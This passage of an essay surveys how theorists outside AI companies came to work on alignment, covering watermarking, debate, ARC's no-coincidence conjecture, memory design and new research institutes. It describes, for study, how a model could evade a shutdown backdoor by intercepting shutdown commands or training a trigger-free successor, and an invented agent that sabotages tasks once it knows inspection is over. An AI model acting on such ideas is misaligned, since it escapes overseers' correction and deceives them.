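because the probabilities add up to 1 and the powers of $m$ cancel. Aaronson found that this was the part people thought counterintuitive. The scheme leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes only the source of the randomness.

To check a text, the detector needs the key but not the model. It recomputes $r$ for every token and adds up $\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$. The word "clear" contributes $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. In text written without the key, $r$ is a random number and the average contribution is 1. In watermarked text, the winning tokens tend to have a high $r$. A winner that had probability 1/2 contributes 1.5 on average, and one with probability 1/4 contributes $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \frac14 \approx 2.08$. A choice like the one in the table therefore contributes about 1.79 on average.

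A hundred such choices would score around 179. Ordinary text of the same length would score around 100, with a standard deviation of 10. Real text offers fewer open choices, because the next word is often nearly certain. If only one token in ten were as open as this one, a typical watermarked passage would need about 1,500 tokens to score three standard deviations above ordinary text. A text with only one good wording, such as a multiplication table, can't carry a watermark.

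Cryptographers soon improved on this scheme. Since $r$ depends only on the key and the last few tokens, someone who repeated a question would keep getting the same answer and could guess that something was wrong. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir defined a watermark as undetectable if no efficient observer without the key can notice it, however many questions they ask, and showed how to build one. Christ and Gunn then wrote *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024), on watermarks that survive random changes to some of the text. With three further authors, they strengthened these codes in *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2025). Boaz Barak and his co-authors, however, argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that an attacker who can judge quality and make small edits can remove any watermark without spoiling the text.

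By late 2025 Aaronson credited Christ, Gunn, Zamir and Barak with insights well beyond his own. He said it is still open whether one can watermark the ideas in a text so that the mark survives translation. His own scheme fails if a student asks for an essay in French and then translates it.

Christ was at Columbia, Gunn was a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Zamir was at Tel Aviv University. Aaronson mentions that Gunn had been an undergraduate at Austin, but he mentions no grant or fellowship that brought the three to the subject. OpenAI paid for the original idea through Aaronson's salary, and Google DeepMind has put something very similar into its Gemini models.

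Christ and Gunn would probably pass the test for sustained outside research if watermarking counted as alignment. They have also moved closer to backdoors, a subject that does count. Goldwasser's 2022 paper argued that someone could plant an undetectable trigger in certain machine-learning models, and Aaronson reports that Gunn, Christ and Neekon Vafa have pointed out technical problems with the paper. UK AISI's agenda lists backdoors both as a danger and as a possible safety measure.

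The safety measure would be a secret phrase that makes a misbehaving model shut down, hidden so well that the model couldn't find it in its own weights. Aaronson points out that a model could evade shutdown without finding the phrase, by wrapping itself in code that intercepts anything resembling a shutdown command or by training a successor that lacks the trigger. He would like a definition of a backdoor that a model can remove only by giving up more of its abilities than it is willing to lose. Cryptographers who came to alignment through watermarking are well placed to work on this new question.

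### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed debate in 2018. For example, suppose Alice claims that a 1,024-step calculation gives a certain result, and the judge has time to check only one step. Alice states the value after step 512. Bob, who knows the true value, says which half contains the error, and they repeat this with the disputed half. After ten rounds one step remains, and the judge checks it.

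With perfect debaters, a judge with modest computing power can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer took. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a stronger version in which the debaters can cross-examine each other. But a theorem about perfect debaters has limited use for real AI systems because their computing power is finite.

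Aran Nayebi notes another complication in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), an early version of the paper he presented in London. The proof of IP=PSPACE no longer works when the judge has to consult human opinions, because it rewrites a computation as algebra and nobody can do that to a person's judgement. Complexity theorists therefore couldn't simply apply their best-known result on interactive proofs.

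Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, at Google DeepMind, dealt with part of this in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate. They proved that an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with far more. Nayebi objects that the method leaves out tasks that have no justification short enough for people to check. It also assumes that human judgements are correct and unbiased.

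The next difficulty was the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano had already described in 2020. Suppose Alice now offers an argument with 1,024 steps, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob may be sure that the conclusion is wrong, but in each round he has to guess which half of the remaining steps contains the flaw. His chance of guessing right ten times in a row is $1/1{,}024$, so Alice almost always wins without having to understand her own argument.

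Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 as a remedy. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into parts, Bob estimates the probability that each part is true, and Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. If Bob gives each of the 1,024 steps a probability of 1,023/1,024 and treats them as independent, the whole argument gets

$$\left(\frac{1{,}023}{1{,}024}\right)^{1{,}024} \approx 37\%.$$

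So Bob can doubt the conclusion without locating the error, and Alice gains nothing from a flaw that she can't find either.

In this example, a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point in Bob's estimates changes the verdict. If he had put each step at 99.99%, the whole argument would have come to about 90%. The theorems only cover stable arguments, where small changes in the estimates barely affect the conclusion, for instance because several independent pieces of evidence support it. UK AISI points out that evidence from an AI system may look independent when it all comes from one source. The theorems also require Bob to have more computing power than Alice by a certain factor, and the proof that he has a good strategy relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time.

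Here are the main theoretical papers and posts in order:

| Year | Authors | Where they worked | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Irving, Christiano, Amodei | OpenAI | The debate game |
| 2020 | Barnes, Christiano | OpenAI | Cross-examination, obfuscated arguments |
| 2023 | Brown-Cohen, Irving, Piliouras | Google DeepMind | Doubly-efficient debate |
| 2025 | Nayebi | Carnegie Mellon | Debate as a special case of reaching agreement |
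| 2025 | Brown-Cohen, Irving, Piliouras | Google DeepMind, UK AISI | Prover-estimator debate |
| 2026 | Lechner, Pathak and colleagues | Mostly the Vector Institute | Debaters who must learn how the judge decides |
| 2026 | Li, Xun and colleagues | Austin, Berkeley, Google DeepMind | Debate with arguments that are sensitive to small errors |

For about seven years, nearly all the progress came from people at AI companies. Irving then moved to UK AISI and kept working on the problem there. These researchers continued their work, but they were neither newcomers nor outsiders.

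Nayebi's paper is less about debate than about how much communication alignment needs. For two agents and one task, the number of messages he needs grows at most like

$$D + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2},$$

where $D$ is the number of possible states of the task, $\varepsilon$ is how closely the agents have to agree, and $\delta$ is the chance that they fail. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000, but a task with 30 yes-or-no details has about a billion states. Aaronson's theorem from 2005 has no $D$ in it because it assumes that both agents start with the same beliefs. Nayebi drops that assumption, since nobody can expect every AI system to share its user's beliefs on every task.

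He is an outsider, and UK AISI's Challenge Fund has supported him, but he holds positions in machine learning, neuroscience and robotics, so he may not be a theorist by the definition used here. The 2026 papers come closer to what recruiters want. Pathak, who co-wrote the first, acknowledges ARIA and Coefficient Giving, and Xun came from a department where a well-known theorist was already interested in alignment. The other co-authors' support is harder to trace. Because both papers came out this year, a second paper by the same people can't count before 2027.

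### ARC's no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that if an outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the decimal expansion of $\pi$ instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for an explanation. ARC hopes something similar is true of neural networks. A trained network does things that a random one almost never would, and ARC wants to find out why.

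Eric Neyman turned this hope into a precise statement in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, published in early 2025. The statement concerns reversible circuits, in which every step can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. A reversible circuit $C$ with $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits has property $P$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros.

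A random circuit should almost never have this property. When $n = 5$ there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ inputs that end in five zeros, and each has a 1 in 32 chance of giving an output that does too. About 32 of them should, and the chance that none does is roughly one in 100 trillion. The conjecture is that some fast checking program $V$ exists such that

- for every circuit with property $P$, there is a reasonably short hint that makes $V$ accept the circuit;
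- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no hint makes $V$ accept.

The hint stands for the reason behind the coincidence. Finding it may be hard, but checking it has to be easy.

Neyman also described two drafts that failed. ARC first considered circuits with a single output bit that is always 1. This failed because a checker could try a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1. Random circuits with one output bit also often compute a constant, so the "coincidence" wasn't surprising. In the second draft, the circuits had several output bits and never produced all zeros. Sampling no longer worked as a check, but random circuits still behaved badly. ARC switched to reversible circuits because random ones seem to scramble their inputs thoroughly.

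With 100% in place of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. ARC's version is much weaker, but ARC suspects that if it is true, nobody can prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics, because there may be no way to rule out a circuit that has the property by pure luck. Researchers could still try to refute it or find a checker that seems to work.

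Aaronson prefers a version about neural networks, in which the task is to tell two cases apart. The network takes $2n$ bits and produces $n$ numbers, and an output with only negative numbers represents a catastrophe.

- **The NO-case:** the network's weights are random.
- **The YES-case:** for every input, at least one of the output numbers is positive.

A single catastrophic input proves that a network isn't in the YES-case. Christiano conjectures that a short hint can also give strong evidence that a network is in it. Aaronson is sceptical, and suspects that networks with this unlikely property may usually have it for some inscrutable reason. ARC's own experiments point the other way. Neyman reports that small circuits with the property have very obvious structure, though this may be weak evidence about large ones.

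The neural version makes sense only if random networks behave like random functions, and many don't. This is the question that Dunbar and Aaronson answered. A network applies a simple function $\sigma$, the activation function, to the numbers inside it at every layer. Take two different inputs whose signals have correlation $k$ at one layer. In a very wide network, the correlation at the next layer is a sum of powers of $k$ with non-negative coefficients, and its constant term is

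$$\frac{\left(\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]},$$

where $z$ is a standard normal variable. If the average of $\sigma$ isn't zero, unrelated inputs become correlated after one layer. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that, for nonlinear $\sigma$, the correlation between any two inputs fades to zero with depth exactly when this average is zero. (The inputs must not be multiples of each other.)

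A common activation function, tanh, has average zero. Another, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doesn't, but subtracting a constant fixes it. Aaronson's written talk gives the constant as $1/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.56$, which is a slip. The average of ReLU is

$$\int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40,$$

as the paper has it. The difference matters, as one can see by following two inputs that start with correlation 0.5:

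| Activation function | After 1 layer | After 2 | After 3 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1 |
| ReLU minus $1/\sqrt{\pi}$ | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.42 | about 0.29 |
| ReLU minus $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0 |

With plain ReLU, a deep random network eventually responds the same way to all inputs. Shifting ReLU by the wrong constant leaves the network's responses to different inputs permanently correlated, and only the right constant makes them independent.

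The result generally requires the width to grow exponentially with the depth, and the proof uses an approximation, taken from a textbook on neural network theory, that neglects small effects of finite width. Even under these conditions, the outputs are less independent than those of random reversible circuits.

The conjecture that Dunbar and Aaronson state at the end also seems to need a correction. Its network has $n$ input bits and $n$ outputs, so a random network has $2^n$ inputs, each with a $2^{-n}$ chance of an all-negative output, and therefore one catastrophic input on average. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have none. The checker would have to accept all of these, but the conjecture requires it to reject 99% of random networks. With $2n$ input bits, as in Aaronson's talk, the problem disappears.

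Glauber De Bona, a computer scientist who had left an assistant professorship to do independent research on alignment, noticed a smaller flaw in ARC's wording. He asked whether the 99% should apply only to circuits without the property. Hilton replied for ARC that either version was fine and that De Bona's was a bit more natural. De Bona then had an idea that grew too long for a comment and became *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025). The paper proves that, under one further plausible assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger forms.

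This is a good example of how outside work starts, but De Bona was already working on alignment, so he doesn't count as a newcomer. Neither does Aaronson, so only Dunbar's case is still open.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) formulated the conjecture in 2023 but has mostly moved on from it. ARC hadn't worked on it directly for a while by the time it posted *A computational no-coincidence principle* on the Alignment Forum. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, its research in 2025 centred on the more concrete goal of beating random sampling at predicting what a network will do.

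ARC's staff have since published a result on the task in its white-box contest. For a network of width $n$, sampling takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) prove in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that a method that reads the weights takes only about $n/\varepsilon^2$ time, provided that the required error is small enough and the activation functions are polynomials. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and computes the means, the correlations and increasingly fine corrections layer by layer. In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256, it sometimes outperformed sampling by a factor of more than 100, and it did best on rare events.

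The paper cites Dunbar and Aaronson, but a citation alone doesn't count as building on their work. Mike Winer, one of the paper's first authors, gives his own view in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. He thinks the sampling problem would be easy to divide among academics, with one working on transformers (the networks behind current language models) and another on a system from condensed matter physics. The no-coincidence principle remains part of ARC's plan, but he admits that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example, and he would treat continued failure as "a huge red flag".

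### Economic theory and agents that forget

Nobody has reduced Bergemann and Morris's project to a single question, unlike the other three. UK AISI describes two threads. One is a model of how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its user's preferences over time, and of the trade-offs this creates. The other is "memory design", the study of what an AI system should remember and forget.

An invented example shows why an economist would find memory interesting. An overseer gives an AI agent ten tasks and inspects one of them, chosen at random. The agent gains 1 each time it sabotages a task without being caught, and loses $L$ if the overseer catches it. If it remembers nothing from one task to the next, every task carries a 10% chance of inspection. Sabotage is then a bad bet whenever

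$$0.1\,L > 0.9, \quad\text{that is, } L > 9.$$

An agent with memory will notice when the inspection has happened, and after that no penalty can deter it. On average, 4.5 tasks remain at that point. The overseer could instead decide at random, separately for each task, whether to inspect, but then she could not control the total number of inspections.

Forgetting also has a drawback, since an agent that forgets everything can't learn what its user likes. Human employees can't forget things by agreement, so economists have had little practical reason to treat memory as something an employer can choose.

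Bergemann and Morris are newcomers and outsiders, but their grant dates only from February 2026, and theoretical economists often spend years on a paper. Even if their first paper had appeared the day the grant was announced, a second couldn't count before February 2027.

### Why did some of them grow?

| Problem | First stated | First outside follow-up | Known support for outsiders | Result so far |
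|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 2022 | 2023 | No programme that Aaronson mentions | Lasting, but not alignment |
| Debate | 2018 | 2025 | UK AISI, ARIA, Coefficient Giving | Open until at least 2027 |
| No-coincidence conjecture | 2025 | 2025 | Coefficient Giving, through Aaronson | Open until October 2027 |
| Economics of AI agents | 2025 | Project funded in 2026 | UK AISI | Too early |

How clearly a problem was stated does not explain the differences well. The no-coincidence conjecture fits in a paragraph, and De Bona responded within weeks, but it has few known follow-ups. Debate had a clear theorem in 2018, but outsiders took seven years to begin working on it. In watermarking, cryptographers became interested first and then supplied the exact definition.

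Having someone to answer questions probably helps. Hilton's reply came before De Bona's post, Brown-Cohen co-wrote the paper by Li and colleagues, and Aaronson worked directly with Dunbar. But all four problems had such a person, at least at first, so this can't explain why one grew faster than another. Such a person might still be necessary, and the economics project could test this, since members of the UK AISI team that ran the grants have left.

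Funding explains even less of the early growth. Watermarking spread without any known grant call. The economics project, the youngest of the four, probably has the largest grant. Grants may matter more later, when professors need to pay students to continue the work.

Watermarking may instead have grown because cryptographers already had the tools and somewhere to publish. Pseudorandom functions, precise definitions of what an observer can detect, and error-correcting codes were standard, and *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* appeared at CRYPTO, one of the field's main conferences. A cryptographer could work on watermarks without losing a year, as theorists usually do when they change subject.

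If this is right, research should also have grown on other problems that suit the same tools, even those without a commercial use. Research on backdoors fits this prediction fairly well. UK AISI's reading list on backdoors has papers from 2022, 2024 and 2025, and the theory conference ITCS published one by Christiano, Hilton and two colleagues in 2025. However, Goldwasser, a very productive cryptographer, worked on several of the others, so part of the growth may be due to her.

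Debate fits too, although the old tools didn't quite work. By 2018 interactive proofs had been a mature subject for decades, but the central theorem failed once the judge had to consult people. Outsiders came to the problem after Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had rebuilt part of the theory. The no-coincidence conjecture uses familiar vocabulary, but there is no known method of attack and the people who posed it doubt that anyone could prove it, so it is a risky starting point for a young complexity theorist. Dunbar and Aaronson made progress by proving a related result with tools from the theory of wide networks.

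Another difference is that people wanted watermarks. Aaronson's colleagues begged him for a way to catch students who cheat with ChatGPT, and schools, publishers and AI companies all had some use for the results. Nobody outside the field is asking for a better form of debate. Watermarking had both demand and ready-made tools, so that case can't show which mattered more. The economics project should help to separate them, because Bergemann and Morris have the tools and respected journals to publish in, but no comparable demand. If other economists take up memory design within two or three years, the explanation based on tools will look much stronger.

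## New institutes that employ theorists full time

Bergemann and Morris kept their university posts when they won money from the Alignment Project, as professors with grants normally do. In 2026 several senior researchers went further and set up organisations, looked for donors and began hiring theorists to work on alignment full time. ARC has employed theorists full time for years on a small scale.

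These institutes are part of the alignment field but separate from the AI companies. By the test used here, their employees' work isn't outside research, because the institute sets the problems and pays for the research. Institutes can still help outside research indirectly, if a university theorist takes up one of their open problems, a visitor continues the work after returning home, or an institute gives some of its money to outside researchers.

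### Resolution

Researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a non-profit that applies singular learning theory to alignment, launched Resolution, originally called Sequent, in June 2026. Irving leads its research and is continuing his work on debate, which he previously pursued at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and UK AISI. Another founder, Daniel Murfet, left a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people by mid-2028, with a large office in Berkeley and some staff in London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

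The founders plan to pursue many lines of theory and experiment at once, and admit that all of them could fail. They hope to prove asymptotic guarantees for neural networks under simplifying assumptions about training, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. They don't expect to prove the guarantees without such assumptions.

Resolution's only funding so far is a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The foundation has committed $108 million and will provide the other $52 million if Resolution hires successfully and needs the computing. The committed money includes a small budget for grants to other people's alignment research, the only part of the $160 million that could directly pay for outside research as defined here.

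The grant is more than four times the $36.6 million that the same foundation gave in November 2025 to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient Giving expects to give away about $2 billion in 2026, half of it for global health.

Resolution's early hires came largely from within AI alignment. Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, names five members of a team that will try to develop new theory for understanding minds, in the spirit of MIRI's earlier work. At least three of them, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant, used to work at MIRI. Resolution has also advertised for philosophers, in *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*.

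MIRI is a discouraging precedent for Resolution. From 2013 to 2018 it concentrated on foundational mathematical problems, ran workshops for researchers from other backgrounds, and paid groups around the world to hold their own. Yet very few theorists were working on alignment in 2022. Resolution could still do better, because MIRI had much less money and worked on problems further from anything academics already studied.

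### The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence

The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Adam Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start it. Goldwasser co-invented zero-knowledge proofs and won the Turing Award. She and Vaikuntanathan had both already worked on the 2022 paper about undetectable backdoors. Kalai's research includes learning theory and game theory, according to SCAI's *Adam KALAI* (2025).

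RESI's *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence* proposes to do for AI safety what cryptographers did for encryption, by defining vague ideas exactly and then inventing mechanisms that satisfy the definitions. Goldwasser's early work shows what a definition can achieve.

Suppose a company sends an encrypted "yes" or "no", using a public key and a scheme that always encodes the same message in the same way. An eavesdropper can't decode it directly, but she can encrypt "yes" and "no" herself and see which one matches. A definition of security therefore had to require more than that an opponent can't decode a typical message. In 1982 Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a stricter one. In effect, an opponent chooses two messages, receives one of them encrypted, picked at random, and should do no better than guess which it is. Any scheme that always encodes a message in the same way fails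 this test, so designers of public-key encryption had to build randomness into it.

UK AISI's first guess at defining honesty has a similar form. But cryptographers could say what an eavesdropper wanted to learn. If Aaronson is right that nobody can yet describe a well-behaved AI system that precisely, even a team of excellent cryptographers might spend years on definitions that fail to capture good behavior.

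RESI plans to organise its research in working groups, whose leaders will decide how each one runs. When it published its plans, it had not yet chosen the leaders or topics. Possible topics include verification, incentives, cryptographic mechanisms and the law. RESI also promises an active visitor programme, and visitors who return to universities could continue their research there.

The institute's donation page, *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI)*, names the Edward Charles Foundation as its host and lists two individual donors, Nick Fitz and Adrien Ecoffet. The list may include only people who gave through that page, so it is weak evidence about the institute's budget.

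### ARC and a physicist who telephoned a friend

ARC had two researchers at the time of its first contest and now has eight employees, according to Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a Romanian account of a New York Times report. Christiano, ARC's founder, was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and has since returned to ARC. Rob Wiblin, who introduced his recent lectures, describes leading ARC as his primary role. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

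Mike Winer, who joined ARC in 2024, is the sort of person these institutes want. He was about to start a job with the string theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton when he began reading about chatbots in February 2023. After several miserable months he rang a mental health counsellor and a childhood friend who worked at ARC. His account mentions no workshop, grant or prize. ARC was useful to him because it could offer him a job once he had decided to work on alignment.

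Winer now makes the case to others. He told a group of mathematicians visiting from Berkeley that he sees about a 50% chance of people losing control of powerful AI within five years, and a 1% chance that ARC helps to prevent a catastrophe. He argued that even a 1% chance was probably worth more than anything else they could do. His argument depends on the 50% estimate, and Antena 3 notes that professional forecasters put the risk of human extinction from AI below 1%.

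Other institutes employ theorists alongside engineers. LawZero, for example, which started in 2025 with nearly $30 million (The Decoder, *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*), is mainly trying to build a safe system.

### The founders' case

Resolution's founders start from the view that superintelligence may arrive within a few years and that the companies' experimental methods probably won't show in advance that it is safe. Christiano is more alarmed and sees a high risk that AI systems take over within three years. Doctorates take too long to help if these timelines are right, but training students might well be the best use of the money if superintelligence is 20 years away.

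The founders also argue that universities and small non-profits work too slowly. Coefficient Giving confirmed their own grant six weeks after the first conversation. UK AISI took longer over the Alignment Project, but it had hundreds of applications to read, while Coefficient Giving was deciding on one organisation with well-known founders.

Another of Resolution's premises is that different areas of theory need frequent contact. It argues that groups that share ideas every six months will have few chances to combine them before superintelligence arrives. Over three years they would have six, compared with about 150 for people who meet every week.

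One of its examples concerns debate. Game theorists may prove that two debaters have a safe equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither can improve on alone, but the proof is no use if training never gets there. A toy game shows how this can happen. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two players' distances from the equilibrium, and suppose the first player scores $xy$ and the second loses the same amount. If each training step of size $\eta$ moves both players towards better scores, the new distances are $x+\eta y$ and $y-\eta x$, and

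$$(x+\eta y)^2 + (y-\eta x)^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

Unless the players start exactly at the equilibrium, every step takes them further from it. With $\eta = 0.1$, a hundred steps increase the distance by about 65%. Other training rules do reach the equilibrium in this game, and a learning theorist could tell the game theorist which ones.

It is less clear that the two of them need the same employer. Resolution's founders say they were inspired by how well Timaeus and UK AISI's alignment team worked together, but those were separate organisations at the time. The paper on sensitive debates also has authors at three institutions. And since Resolution will have staff in London and Melbourne, many conversations within it will be video calls.

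The founders' newest argument is that theory becomes more useful for discarding bad ideas now that AI systems can do part of the mathematics and run many of the experiments. In an example with invented numbers, AI agents propose 1,000 ideas, of which ten are good, and an experiment passes 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones. About nine good ideas and 99 bad ones pass, so only 8% of those left are good. A theoretical check with the same error rates then leaves about eight good ideas and ten bad ones, and 45% are good. The improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes, so the second adds very little if both rest on the same wrong definition of safety.

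Automation is expensive, which favours large institutes. Resolution expects AI companies to withhold their best models from groups without strong security, and a large organisation can spread the cost of that security over many projects. This seems a better argument for a large institute than daily contact, because a department with two alignment theorists could easily arrange a weekly call but could never afford such security.

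### What else the money could buy

| | Alignment Project, first round | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £27 million, about $36 million | $108 million, and $52 million more on conditions |
| Recipients | 60 projects | One organisation |
| Who sets the questions | UK AISI's agenda, then the applicants | Research directors |
| The theorist's old job | Usually kept | Usually given up |
| If the money stops | Professors still have a salary | Staff need another employer |

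Resolution's base funding would pay for 180 projects at the Alignment Project's apparent average of about $600,000 per project, or for 65 groups like Aaronson's for three years. Funding all 41 finalists that UK AISI rejected would cost about $25 million, less than a quarter of the base.

These comparisons overstate what grants could do, since there may not be 65 theorists of Aaronson's ability who want to work on alignment. Professors with grants also still teach and work on other subjects, and few university groups can pay for large amounts of computing. Resolution's founders could fairly reply that many small grants would not address the problem of speed.

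Grants are better than institutes at keeping people in the field after the money runs out, because professors can continue the work on their university salaries, as Aaronson did. If Resolution failed to raise more money, its theorists would have to find new jobs, and some could find them only at AI companies.

### Objections

A single large institute could narrow the range of ideas in the field. Timaeus and UK AISI's team used to decide separately what to study, but their former members now share a budget and a head of research. To counter this, Resolution has a federal structure in which a handful of research directors have wide freedom over their subjects, hiring and team culture. They still report to Irving, and Coefficient Giving funds them all. It also supports Aaronson, so a change in its priorities could affect much of the field.

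Resolution stayed outside the AI companies partly so that it could speak out if it finds only obstacles. Its future funding could make this harder. It would eventually like to raise at least ten times its first target of $100 million to $150 million, and it expects new charitable money from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's planned stock market listing. TNW points out that the budget for checking on AI companies may come to depend on what those companies are worth, so a fall in their share prices would leave less money for independent researchers.

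Another worry is that the institutes will compete for the same few senior people, and Resolution acknowledges that it may add to the shortage. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, has said that government AI safety institutes struggle to keep their staff, and Coefficient Giving now funds one of the places those staff go to. A professor who joins an institute may also stop training doctoral students, some of whom would have become professors.

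AI companies compete with these institutes for theorists. Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced that he would join OpenAI to work on safety. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reports that he thinks a machine-learning laboratory is the best place for that work. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count of 29 private AI laboratories founded in two years, with $23 billion between them. Resolution says its pay is well above what universities and non-profits usually offer, but it won't match the equity that leading companies give their staff.

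Junior researchers may lose the most. Resolution has no plans to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and admits that it may unintentionally reduce their opportunities. But Gillen expects the agent foundations team to take interns and juniors later, and MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts* lists one of Resolution's founders as a mentor, though he mentors on founding organisations and building the field. RESI promises to protect the credit and careers of its junior researchers.

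The policy towards juniors is reasonable if superintelligence arrives in two or three years, before they could finish training. If it takes ten, the field will need people with good research judgement, which Resolution itself says people acquire through long experience and intensive mentoring.

### When AI systems can prove the theorems

In January 2026, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at Toronto, thought the best models could solve problems at about the level of a math contest. That was out of date by May, according to *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026). An OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture that, among $n$ points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than $n$. The model found arrangements in which this number grows at least like $n^{1+\delta}$ for some fixed $\delta > 0$.

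More results followed within months. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that Claude found a counterexample in higher dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known algebra problem, and that OpenAI said its next model had solved ten major open problems.

AI models may soon settle the most precise questions on UK AISI's agenda faster than a newcomer could read the background, which threatens the usual reason to recruit theorists. Customers of Aaronson's consulting shop might also ask a model first.

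Cost is still a constraint, at least for the hardest problems. Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations That Suit*, an opinion piece, says that an OpenAI team spent about $15 million to $20 million on computing for one problem with a $1 million prize. That would pay for nine to 12 groups like Aaronson's for three years. But the team was rushing to beat a rumoured rival, and most lemmas in alignment should be far easier.

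Resolution believes that research takes more than proving clearly stated theorems, and that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. ARC's experience supports this. The first draft of its no-coincidence conjecture was flawed, and a model asked to prove it could have returned a correct proof that only someone who knew what ARC was after would have recognized as worthless.

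Software such as Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but it can't tell whether the theorem is useful for understanding AI systems. Resolution also cites *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, which discusses mistakes that are hard to catch because they depend on research judgement.

Winer's own use of ChatGPT had more mixed results. He had a conjecture about simplified networks that he couldn't prove, and asked ChatGPT to state it precisely. In 77 seconds it produced two pages of research-level mathematics. He then told it to prove or disprove the conjecture without tricks that avoided the spirit of the question. It called the conjecture plausible and returned unfinished arguments. After more than two further hours of work, he was still urging it to look harder for counterexamples.

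The model wrote the formal definition, which is supposed to be the human's job, and the proof was harder. Winer still supplied the idea and knew what would count as cheating. But the division between his work and the model's is already less clear than Resolution suggests, and it may change again soon. Resolution also intends to collect examples of good judgement from its experts so that models can learn it, which means its theorists would be helping to train models that could replace them.

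For now, recruiters should probably look for people who can choose a problem and recognise a useless answer. Such people tend to be senior, which makes the shortage worse. Some of the work will instead be checking results produced by AI. Reese Pathak, a statistics postdoc and one of Winer's visitors, had spent weeks on hundreds of new results from OpenAI. He called the machines' reasoning alien and couldn't follow some of the proofs.

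More mathematicians may be willing to move into AI safety. Tsimerman told Understanding AI that he was directing people into the field as much as he could, and that AI would very shortly surpass professional mathematicians at their current work. Many of the 20 or so mathematicians interviewed for the article were more optimistic, and some had found AI helpful in their research, but only in limited ways.

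Other mathematicians are angry with AI companies. According to Truthout, twenty-seven Fields medallists have signed a statement accusing the companies of using famous open problems to publicize their products. Mathematicians who feel this way but worry about AI may prefer an independent institute to OpenAI.

Pathak asked Winer whether to take a job that could lead to a permanent university post, given how uncertain academic life had become. An institute can offer Pathak colleagues and a problem that matters to him. But Resolution is only four months old, so there is little evidence yet that a job there would last longer than the university job he would be giving up.
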